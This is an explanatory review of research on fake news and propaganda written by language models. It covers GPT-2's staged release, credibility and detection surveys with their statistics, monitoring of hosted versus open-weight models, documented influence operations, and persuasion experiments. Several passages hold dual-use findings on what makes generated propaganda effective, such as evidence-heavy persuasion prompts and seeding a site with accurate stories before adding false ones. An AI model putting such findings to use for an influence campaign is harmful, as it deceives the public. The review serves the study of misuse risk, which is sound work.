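# Fake news written by language models: how the risk is assessed and what evidence of misuse looks like

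## The question and its first case, GPT-2

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Given the first line of a news report, it continues in the same style, whether or not the events happened. This makes it useful for disinformation, which is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive. Before releasing a new model, a developer therefore has to judge how much disinformation it might lead to, usually with little evidence. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later built ChatGPT, first worked through this problem publicly in 2019 with a model called GPT-2. It released the model in four steps over nine months and had outside researchers study it during that time.

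### How GPT-2 wrote, and why that caused alarm

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, describes how the model was built. The company collected 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text, by following links that users of the forum Reddit had rated well. During training, the model predicts each word from all the words before it, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct word slightly more probable. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. To write new text, the model starts from the user's opening and repeatedly adds a word chosen at random from the most likely next words, without checking whether its sentences are true.

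GPT-2 could stay coherent for a page or more, but it usually took a few tries to get a good sample, so anyone who wanted a passable fake article in 2019 usually had to generate several and choose one. Even on topics common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, only about half the samples were reasonable. The bad ones repeated themselves, changed the subject for no reason or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

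OpenAI named four abuses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People already did all of this by hand. The worry was that a model would make it much cheaper, because a propagandist pays human writers for every article, while a model that is already running produces another for very little. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind these models, wrote the day after the announcement that such a tool might enlarge disinformation campaigns by orders of magnitude (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, 2019). He guessed that the most likely abuser was a foreign government that already ran such campaigns, and that training a comparable model would cost it only about $100,000.

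Such a campaign is called an influence operation: an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Influence operations overlap with disinformation, but their messages can be true and deceive people only about who is speaking. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) described two ways a model could help the operators besides saving wages. Investigators often catch fake accounts through small slips, such as a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error, and a fluent model makes fewer of these than a foreign writer does. Investigators also catch campaigns by finding the same text pasted across many accounts, which operators can avoid by having a model word each post differently.

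### Four releases in nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It held back the larger versions, the training code and the web pages the model was trained on. OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use large models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was the right one. It knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the issue. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

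The 355-million-parameter version followed in May. OpenAI now had a term for what it was doing: staged release, which means publishing versions of a model from smallest to largest, with time between them to study the effects. In deciding on this step the company weighed, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how much human work the process still needed, how soon others would catch up and whether there were signs of abuse. It also shared the two larger versions privately with partners, and published a large set of GPT-2's outputs so that outsiders could work on detection. (Early accounts give the two smallest models 117 and 345 million parameters. That was a counting error, which OpenAI later acknowledged in OpenAI's *gpt-2*, the public code repository.)

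In August OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version and named four partner institutions that were studying both this model and the unreleased full one. Cornell University was studying how susceptible people are to disinformation from language models. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. A group at the University of Texas at Austin was studying how to detect generated text, meaning text written by a language model, with or without human selection and editing. The group wanted to know whether statistical methods still detect such text after the model has been fine-tuned, which means trained further on a chosen set of texts to change the style or content of its output. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias.

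By that point OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It still withheld the full model for a few more months, and allowed that a partner's finding or malicious use of the August version might change the plan.

Neither did. In November 2019 OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. Other developers had released larger ones since August, so the last step probably added little to what was already available; OpenAI's reason for finishing the sequence was to leave other developers a complete example of a staged release. It closed with five findings:

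1. People find GPT-2's output convincing, with a credibility score (a rating built from readers' answers on how believable, accurate and clear a text is) of 6.91 out of 10 for the full model.
2. Extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, as the Middlebury researchers showed for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism.
3. Detecting generated text is hard, and OpenAI considered its own detector, with a detection rate of about 95% on the full model's output, too weak to rely on alone.
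4. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.
5. The field needs standards for studying bias in language models.

### Five questions in one phrase

The phrase "convincing fake news" combines at least five questions: whether readers believe the text, whether they can tell that a model generated it, whether it changes their opinions, whether anyone uses a model to write fake news, and whether the result reaches people. Answering one of them often doesn't help answer the others.

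In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, the Cornell researchers reported that readers can notice grammatical or factual errors in generated text and still conclude that the story is authentic. Asking readers whether a machine wrote a story therefore does not measure whether they believe it. OpenAI's 95% figure describes software sorting texts and involves no readers, so it has little bearing on either question.

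Text can pass as human writing without changing readers' opinions. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, ran three experiments with text from GPT-2. People were largely unable to distinguish it from human writing, and their party loyalties affected how credible they found a story, but reading the text did little to change their policy views. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and the company gave the other two researchers early access to the model.

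That result is less reassuring than it seems, because many operators are not trying to change minds. According to the same Brookings article, the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind much of the misinformation around the 2016 US election, aimed to entrench attitudes that people already held. Goldstein and colleagues identify distraction as another aim. An operator can bury an awkward story by filling people's feeds with something else, and the quality of each post then hardly matters.

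Tests of a model cannot show whether anyone actually uses it for propaganda, because that depends on what people do. OpenAI learned this with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. The company had prepared mainly for the abuses it expected, including misleading political content. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that hundreds of actors misused the model for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. The company had not foreseen some of this misuse, and had foreseen the rest but not expected it to be so common.

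An influence operation also has to reach readers. Goldstein and colleagues break one into four requirements: someone has to build a capable model, the operators need access to it, they need a way to distribute what it writes, and the material has to affect its audience. A better model does not directly help with distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case in which operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a supposed institute of experts in Israel, and the typical post drew few views.

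Reaching people does not necessarily influence them. Researchers tend to count clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues consider inadequate measures of social influence. They cite a late 2017 comparison of American Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts and users who had not. It found no substantial effect on political attitudes or engagement.

OpenAI's five findings of November 2019 address only some of these questions. They cover belief, use and detection by software, but not reach or changes of opinion. There was little to study on reach, since nobody had found a campaign that used GPT-2.

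### What the developer can see

How well a developer can answer the question about use depends on how it releases the model. Anyone can download the weights (essentially the parameters) of an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing how they use it. A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, where users send requests and get text back, so the developer can log those requests, set rules and close accounts.

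Every version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released to the public was open-weight. When people ran the model on their own computers, OpenAI could not see their prompts or stop them from using it. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" without being able to monitor this use, and it acknowledged at the time that it could not be aware of all threats.

OpenAI changed course with GPT-3 and offered the model only through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send text to OpenAI's servers (OpenAI, 2020). It did this partly to make money and partly because the models were too big for most customers to run. It also wanted to be able to adjust access if the model turned out to have harmful uses, which would be impossible after an open release. OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live and said it would cut off customers who used the service for spam, radicalisation or astroturfing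 (faking a grassroots movement).

Some arrangements fall in between. Meta gave some outside researchers copies of a 175-billion-parameter model under a licence that banned certain uses, as Goldstein and colleagues note. Honest users can learn the rules from a licence, but it gives the developer no way to monitor use. Anyone who has a model's files can fine-tune it in private, while a host that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the fine-tuning and refuse some requests.

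In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) reported that hosting its models had allowed it, together with Microsoft, to detect and shut out several state-backed hacking groups that were using them. Had the weights been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without touching OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has a commercial interest in hosting, but the technical point holds regardless, and the company made the same point about its own models when it returned to open weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to get past their refusals, and the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

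Still, a company that hosts a model sees only part of an operation. The operators described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) typically combined AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used more than one AI model, so each host could see only the work done with its own. For the supposed Israeli institute, OpenAI's models had written the promotional posts but not the articles on the website, so most of the operation would not have appeared in OpenAI's logs. Investigators checked a sample of 36 articles and found that 34 were copied from material published elsewhere.

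Hosts can search their records for misuse, which open-weight developers cannot do, so the known cases probably lean towards hosted models, whichever kind propagandists prefer. A lack of reports about an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that nobody abuses it.

Language models have improved greatly since GPT-2, which sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models that can search the web and run code. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes them as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. There is also now documented use of language models in real campaigns. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation and an Iranian one that had both used ChatGPT. The Russian operators used it to make fake leaked documents, but Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted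 Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what their front research centre published was the original work of local employees who apparently had no idea whom they were working for.

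## Testing whether readers believe generated news

The credibility score of 6.91 that OpenAI published for the full GPT-2 comes from a survey that Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell ran in October 2019. Solaiman and colleagues (2019) describe the survey in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's full report on the release. Kreps and McCain later published an article with Miles Brundage, and its methods *Appendix* (2020) contains the questionnaire, the code and some of the statistics. Readers can use the two documents to check fairly closely what the score means.

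### Three hundred stories from one sentence

Kreps and McCain tested how believable GPT-2's stories were when nobody picked out the good ones. OpenAI helped them generate 300 stories with each of three versions of the model, which had 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Every story continued the opening sentence of a New York Times article in which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations warned that the American seizure of a cargo ship could endanger disarmament talks.

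A short script then cleaned the stories by deleting advertising lines and invitations to subscribe, cutting the text at the model's end-of-text marker, and removing the last paragraph if it ended mid-sentence. It never discarded a whole story, however bad. The researchers drew 200 stories at random from each set of 300.

About 200 people per model read one story each. Kreps and McCain recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each reader rated how believable the story was, how accurate it was and how clearly it explained the event, with four possible answers to each question. The researchers counted the answers as 1 to 4 and added them up, which gives a sum between 3 and 12. They then moved the sum to a scale from 1 to 10. Both ranges contain ten whole numbers, so this amounts to subtracting 2:

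credibility score = sum of the three answers − 2

| GPT-2 version | Credibility score | Sum of the three answers | Average answer (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | 8.07 | 2.69 |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 8.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 8.91 | 2.97 |

An answer of 3 means "somewhat", so the average reader found the full model's stories somewhat believable, accurate and clear. A score of 6.91 out of 10 sounds a little better than that, partly because the scale starts at 1. A reader who gave the worst answer to every question would score a story 1, and the midpoint is 5.5.

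One of the three questions asks how clear the story is, which has little to do with belief. A reader who found a story very clear but "not very" believable and "not very" accurate would give it 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, which converts to a score of 6, close to the smallest model's average. In 2019 this probably mattered little, because readers' three answers mostly rose and fell together (Cronbach's alpha, which measures such agreement and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.80 and 0.84). It may matter more with models that write better. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, journalism students in China and Vietnam rated generated news above human-written news for readability, sentence structure and the fit of the headline, but their ratings of factual accuracy did not differ significantly.

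Kreps and McCain also asked readers to write down what they were thinking when they judged whether a story was credible. Solaiman and colleagues report that some readers explained away mistakes.

### What 200 readers can and cannot show

The researchers compared the spread of scores as well as the averages. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two groups in the share of readers at or below any given score. That gap was about 5 percentage points between the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions, which is well within chance (p = 0.96). It was more than 60 points between the smallest version and either of the others.

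OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model because it considered the model's advantage over the 774-million-parameter version small. But a difference can fail to reach statistical significance either because it is tiny or because the study had too few readers to detect it.

A standard formula gives the number of readers a study needs. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2, meaning that a typical reader's score lies about 2 points from the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.19 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

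2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.19² ≈ 1,740 readers per model.

Kreps and McCain had about 200. The standard deviation of 2 is an assumption, but it can be checked against the *Appendix*, which reports an average covariance between the three answers of 0.351 for the full model and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.837. The variance of the sum is nine times the average covariance divided by alpha, or 3.78, which gives a standard deviation of 1.94.

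With 200 readers per model, a true gap of 0.19 would have produced a significant result only about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval around the observed gap runs from about −0.2, which would make the full model slightly less believable than the 774-million version, to about +0.6, which is nearly as large as the step of 0.65 between the 355-million and 774-million versions. OpenAI's reading may well be right, since the best single estimate is still a small gap of 0.06 per question, but the survey was too small to rule out a larger one.

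The smallest model's score is also in some doubt. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, quote the averages from the later journal article as 6.65, 6.72 and 6.93. The averages for the two larger models are close to the 2019 figures, but the smallest model's rose from 6.07 to 6.65. If that is correct, quadrupling the size of the model raised its credibility by 0.28 points, and doubling it from 355 to 774 million parameters raised it by only 0.07. These small gains are hard to reconcile with the 60-point difference in spread. They also conflict with the test results in the Appendix, which imply that, on a scale of whole numbers, the averages of the 355-million and 774-million versions were at least 0.17 apart. At least one of these numbers is probably wrong, and the claim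 that readers find larger versions of GPT-2 much more believable depends on which.

### Hand-picked stories

In an earlier test, run between July and September 2019, Kreps and McCain imitated a more careful propagandist, one who speaks good English and has time to choose the best stories. They had GPT-2 continue the first one or two sentences of the Times article, then discarded the least credible stories, judging by grammatical errors, factual errors and digressions. About 500 people per model read either one of the remaining stories or the original article. According to Solaiman and colleagues, about 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible, compared with about 75% for the larger models, close to the figure for the real article.

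Solaiman and colleagues give two different ratios of stories generated to stories kept, so it is unclear how strictly they selected. The selection cannot have been very strict for the smallest model, because two of the blunders they say they filtered out appear in the *Appendix* among the stories that readers saw. One story made the congressman Ted Lieu chairman of a committee that does not exist, and another explained "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. If two thirds of readers found stories like these credible, many of them were probably not reading closely.

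The test may also overstate GPT-2's ability to write believable news. Each generated story began with the human-written sentences that the model had continued, so readers saw one or two paragraphs of real Times reporting before anything invented. A propagandist could do the same, though, by copying the opening of a real article.

The two Cornell tests cannot show how much hand-picking the stories affected their credibility, because the results use different measures. The test of hand-picked stories reports the share of readers who called a story credible, while the test of unselected stories reports an average of three ratings.

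Kreps and colleagues ran one more experiment, with 1,506 people. They took real articles about migrants, a subject that divides Americans by party, from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News, and had the full GPT-2 model continue the first sentence of each. Two people ranked 20 outputs for quality, and the researchers used the best. Even these have odd passages, such as a reference in the Fox continuation to an immigration bulletin available to law enforcement "inside NASA". In a third of the design, the researchers put a warning above the generated story that it might contain false information or AI-generated content. People who read news online every day were better at telling the generated stories from the originals, and more willing to stop believing a generated story when they saw the warning. Democrats and people with college degrees were generally harder to convince.

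This last result matters for the unselected test because its readers were more educated and more Democratic than the American public. Between 58% and 64% had a college degree, compared with about a third of American adults, and about half were Democrats, compared with 32% in a national survey. A representative sample might therefore have given GPT-2 a somewhat higher believability score than 6.91.

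The unselected test's use of a single subject is a more serious limitation, and recruiting more readers would not have fixed it. All its stories are about the same event, and most readers know little about North Korean shipping. GPT-2 might have been less convincing on a subject where readers could check the details from memory, or more convincing on one where they badly wanted the story to be true.

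The unselected test also had no human-written article for comparison, so we can't tell whether 6.91 is far below what real journalism would score or about equal to it. The two hand-picked experiments did include real articles, but none of the three included false news written by a person, which is what a propagandist without a language model would use.

### Guessing who wrote it

Most other researchers used a simpler design, showing people a text and asking whether a human or a machine wrote it. OpenAI did this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com and had models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters write articles of about 200 words for them. A program selected the outputs so that nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, about 80 Americans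 read a mix of real and generated articles and chose among five answers, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

To catch careless readers, the test included articles from a deliberately bad model, which was not given the titles and produced more random text than usual. Readers classified 86% of the articles correctly in that condition, so they were paying attention. They scored 76% with the smallest regular model, 55% with the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% with the full GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. These figures exclude "I don't know" answers, which rose from 3.6% with the bad model to 7.8% with GPT-3. Readers again scored 52% in a second test with articles of about 500 words, even though longer articles might give a model more chances to make mistakes.

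*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports a similar fall with untrained readers, who correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a text 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. In the GPT-3 experiments, they answered "human" two thirds of the time, although the model had written half the texts. If readers answer this way regardless of the text, they will be right about two thirds of the human texts but only one third of the generated ones, which still averages 50%. Their accuracy on generated texts is more relevant to the risk of propaganda than the average.

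Readers' guesses about whether an article was generated do not measure whether they believed it, and GPT-3's articles were not meant to be false, since they had to fit real headlines. The test does show that by 2020 ordinary readers could no longer be relied on to notice that a short news article was generated. It does not show this for trained readers or people using detection software.

### Newer models, and false news by people

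Williams and colleagues asked people to guess whether a human or an AI had written material that a propagandist might want. Between March and June 2024, they tested 13 models, from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 3, on 2,340 people in Britain. The texts were the openings of news articles, profiles for fake social media accounts, posts and replies. Some accused a member of parliament of misusing campaign funds, and others gave a false date for local elections in London. A separate team of people wrote texts to the same instructions. For each kind of material, each participant judged 15 texts from one model and 15 by people.

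For nine of the 13 models, participants took the generated texts for human writing more than half the time. Llama 3's texts passed as human most often, at 62%, followed by those of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. Both rates were higher than the rate for texts written by people. The test used a compressed version of Llama 3, an open-weight model that a propagandist could run privately. Texts about the London elections passed as human 44% of the time on average, compared with 53% for texts about the member of parliament in a left-wing voice and 48% for those in a right-wing voice. The election texts may have been less convincing because the subject requires local detail, but some models also refused to write parts of the material, and readers can easily recognise a refusal as machine-written.

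The consent form told participants that all the content was fictional, so the experiment could not test whether they would have believed it. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) tried to measure belief separately from authorship by having readers rate each text on two sliders, one from human to machine and one from legitimate to fake. They collected 2,318 judgments on texts from six models, including GPT-4o and several small open-weight ones. On average, readers placed each model's texts close to the middle of the human–machine scale, and the differences between models were not significant.

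Their main conclusion, that readers cannot distinguish generated from human-written text, has weaker support than they suggest. About 98% of the texts came from models. If the judgments divide in the same proportion, only about 46 concern human writing, and a comparison with so few would reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about 0.4 standard deviations. The Cornell study had a similar shortage, though not in its control group. The paper's numbers also conflict. It says that 1,054 participants rated at least five texts each, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the number reported.

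Using two scales is still a good idea because readers can often tell that a story is false even when they have little idea whether a person or a machine wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers recognised false generated texts as machine-written 58.6% of the time, not much better than guessing, but recognised them as false 75.1% of the time. They did worse with true generated texts, recognising them as machine-written 44.6% of the time and accepting them as true 65.8% of the time. A propagandist could exploit this by first publishing accurate generated news to build a site's reputation and adding false stories later.

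Unlike the studies above, *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) compared false news generated by a model with false news written by people. It was also far larger than the other studies, with about 27,000 participants in 27 European countries. All the items were about the war between Russia and Ukraine. The real ones came from established news outlets, and the false ones from known sources of misinformation or from recurring false stories about the war. For the generated versions, the researchers gave GPT-4o a headline and asked it for a similar title, a short text and a picture. Each participant saw eight items, two of each kind (real or false, by a human or by GPT-4o), without learning where they came from, and rated how real each one seemed from 1 to 4. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

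People rated real news at 2.60 on average and false news at 2.15. They considered 34% of the false items mostly or completely real, and only 57% of the real ones. Whether a person or a language model had written an item made much less difference. Stefkovics and Gere had predicted that people would find the generated items less believable than the human-written ones, but people rated them slightly higher, at 2.40 against 2.34. Among the false items, GPT-4o's versions scored about 0.05 higher than the human ones, both in countries bordering Russia or Ukraine and elsewhere. This difference is about as large as the gap per question between the two biggest versions of GPT-2, a gap the Cornell survey had no realistic chance of detecting.

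The result is the best available evidence that generated false news is about as believable as human-written false news, but it applies to a fairly narrow task. The researchers supplied the false claim in the headline, so GPT-4o did not have to invent one. Local experts then translated every item, which would have removed most traces of awkward writing from both the generated and human-written items. The generated items also came with generated pictures, so the effect of the text alone is unknown. Like the Cornell survey, the experiment covered only one topic.

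Smaller studies disagree about whether false claims are more convincing when written by people or by language models. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment with 697 people in which readers recognised false tweets by humans slightly more often than false tweets by GPT-3 (scores of 0.92 and 0.89). In an experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues on false claims about COVID-19, people found GPT-4's claims less accurate than human ones but were about equally willing to share them, according to Stefkovics and Gere. The choice of material may explain some of the disagreement. The Decoder reports that the human claims in the COVID-19 experiment came from fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact and Snopes, while GPT-4 was just told to write an incorrect statement about COVID-19. Fact-checkers tend to take up claims that are already spreading, so the experiment probably compared some of the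 more successful human falsehoods with whatever GPT-4 produced at the first attempt.

In practice, a propagandist would revise the model's drafts and choose among them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, with a university competition in which 110 people used language models to make 252 false stories and 84 others tried to detect them. The judges were right about the false stories roughly 60% of the time. That is lower than the 75.1% in *Interrupting the Chain*, perhaps because human effort makes generated stories more convincing, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

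Local knowledge does not always help readers spot false news. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South Africans were better than other readers at recognising true news about South Africa but worse at spotting generated false news about it. They judged stories by whether the content fitted what they knew, so a false story that fitted the local situation could convince them. The other readers paid more attention to style and structure. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

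The newest model named in these experiments is GPT-4o, from 2024, and developers have released much stronger models since. Stronger models may not make it much harder for readers to tell whether a person or a model wrote a story, because readers' accuracy was already close to chance. There is more room for an increase in how often readers believe false stories, since they still rejected most of them.

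### What a sound test needs

A developer testing whether people will believe a new model's false news should begin with the choice of subjects. In the GPT-3 test, readers' accuracy on individual articles ranged from 12% for a piece about a split in the Methodist church to 61% for one about Joaquin Phoenix's dinner jacket, a far wider spread than the difference between GPT-3 and the model a thirteenth of its size. With only one subject, it is easy to mistake the subject's effect for the model's. A better test would use a dozen or more subjects, some familiar to the readers and some not, and include the differences between them in the uncertainty of its result.

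Each generated story should be compared with a real article and a false one written by a person, both on the same subject. The real article shows how much readers believe true news, which can be surprisingly little. The false one shows how convincing a propagandist can already be without the model. Its writers should have a fixed amount of time and the same instructions as the model, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Old hoaxes are a poor substitute because people remember the ones that worked.

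Researchers should test two sets of generated stories. The first should be a random sample of everything the model wrote, including the failures, to show what a fully automatic campaign could publish. For the second, someone should pick the best story out of a fixed number, say 20, and the researchers should report that number and the time it took. They should ask readers the same questions, on the same scale, about both sets to measure how much the picking helps. This benefit will probably shrink as models improve and write fewer bad stories.

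Researchers should ask readers whether they believe a story before asking who wrote it, because readers can infer from the second question that some of the stories are fake. The survey can also include questions about clarity, but the answers should not count toward the belief score.

Before collecting any data, researchers should decide the smallest difference that would matter and use it to set the number of readers. To show that a new model is no more believable than an old one, they should name the largest gap they would accept and test whether the true gap is smaller. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose OpenAI had decided in 2019 that a gap of half a point on the credibility scale was tolerable. With a standard deviation of 2 and one story per reader, about 275 readers per model would have given an 80%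 chance of showing that the two largest versions of GPT-2 were that close, if they were in fact equal. If the true gap was 0.19, the same chance would have required about 515 readers per model.

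## Testing whether generated propaganda changes opinions

A credibility score cannot replace a measure of persuasion. Readers can believe an article without changing their opinions, for instance because it only confirms what they already thought, and they can change their opinions without believing the article. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues showed Americans real propaganda from foreign campaigns. Only 38.7% called it trustworthy, yet the share who agreed with its main claims nearly doubled.

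People's impressions of how persuasive a text is cannot show whether it changes opinions, so researchers have to measure the opinions themselves. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticises OpenAI for relying mainly on such impressions when it assessed its model o1. The paper cites research showing that a message's perceived persuasiveness rarely correlates with its actual effect.

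### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers randomly assign people either to a group that reads the generated article or to a control group that reads nothing relevant. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), for example, used control texts about subjects such as coral reefs or lighthouses. Everyone then rates how far they agree with the article's thesis, its main claim stated in one plain sentence. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should have held similar opinions beforehand, so the difference between them afterwards estimates the effect of reading the article. Some researchers also ask for people's opinions before the reading, which makes the estimate more precise.

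As in a test of belief, another group should read a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. Researchers should also ask everyone for their opinions again some weeks later, because part of the effect fades.

Studies report effects in two units that are easy to confuse because researchers call both percentage points. The first is the share of people who agree with the thesis, so a rise of 10 points means that 10 more people in every 100 agree. The second is the average position on a scale from 0 to 100, which can rise by 10 points because everyone becomes slightly more favourable, even if nobody moves from disagreement to agreement.

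### Real propaganda against GPT-3

The experiment usually cited on article-length propaganda is by Josh Goldstein, who also led the 2023 report on automated influence operations, and his colleagues. They started with six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or other researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. One claimed that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack in Syria, and another that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

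For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating the original article's main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic. The researchers discarded only outputs that were too short or too long.

Researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Each person first rated the theses of four topics without reading anything about them, and these ratings served as the control. They then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated those theses.

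| What people had read about the topic | Share who agreed with the thesis | Gain over control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3, without articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 |
| GPT-3 with an edited prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 |
| Edited prompt, best of three articles on each topic | 52.7% | 28.3 |

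Articles that GPT-3 wrote with almost no human help came within 4 points of the original propaganda. A few weak articles accounted for most of the gap. Two of the 18 never made the intended claim, and without them the difference was no longer statistically significant. Editing the prompt helped about as much. The researchers replaced the excerpt from the original article with their own plain statement of the thesis and corrected the English in the three examples.

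The 52.7% in the last row probably somewhat overstates what a human editor could achieve. The researchers picked the best articles using the same survey answers that produced this figure, so an article could come first partly by luck. If the readers were spread evenly over the articles, each article had about 390 readers, and luck alone would raise the top result among three equally good articles by about 2 points. A propagandist choosing by reading the articles would also sometimes pick the wrong one.

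The survey measured agreement right after people read a single article, with no later follow-up. Most of its theses were factual claims about matters that few Americans had thought much about. This may explain why the effects were much larger than the small changes in policy views that Kreps and colleagues found with GPT-2. Someone who has never heard about Saudi funding for a border wall can easily accept the claim without changing their views on immigration.

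### Written text by later models

Models newer than GPT-3 have improved less at one-way persuasion than their other progress might suggest. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages on ten American political issues, written by 24 models of very different sizes, on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. That fits the GPT-3 result, where leaving out the articles that missed the point closed much of the gap between GPT-3's articles and the original propaganda.

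OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares how persuasive GPT-4o's articles and chatbots are on political topics with how persuasive professional writers' articles are. The model's material was not more persuasive overall, though it was in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI's safety framework then included persuasion as a risk, and the company rated the model's text just inside the "medium" category.

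*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on British adults that included 200-word persuasive messages written by GPT-4o and the larger GPT-4.5. Its published comparisons imply that each message moved readers by about 7 points on a 0 to 100 scale. This is well below the 19 points for GPT-3's propaganda, but the GPT-3 figure is the increase in the percentage of people who agreed, and the British messages concerned political issues on which many readers probably already had opinions.

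Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, with minimal changes. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories with a political slant, and the site's output rose. The researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their theses. The copied ones did so slightly more, but the difference was not significant. With about 440 readers for each period, the survey could have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness. Asking whether people agreed "with the author" may also have encouraged them to say yes.

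These results suggest that models became roughly as good as human propagandists at writing articles several years ago and then improved little. The newest model named in any of them is GPT-4.5, from early 2025, so it is uncertain how well the much stronger models of late 2026 write propaganda articles.

### Conversation persuades more than an article

Unlike an article, a chatbot can respond to a person's particular objections. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 people talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Chatbot experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much a fake news site changes opinions, but they are relevant to an operator who runs accounts that argue with people.

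The researchers also varied how the models argued. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Prompts based on storytelling, moral values or careful listening did less well. Across strategies, the more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded people.

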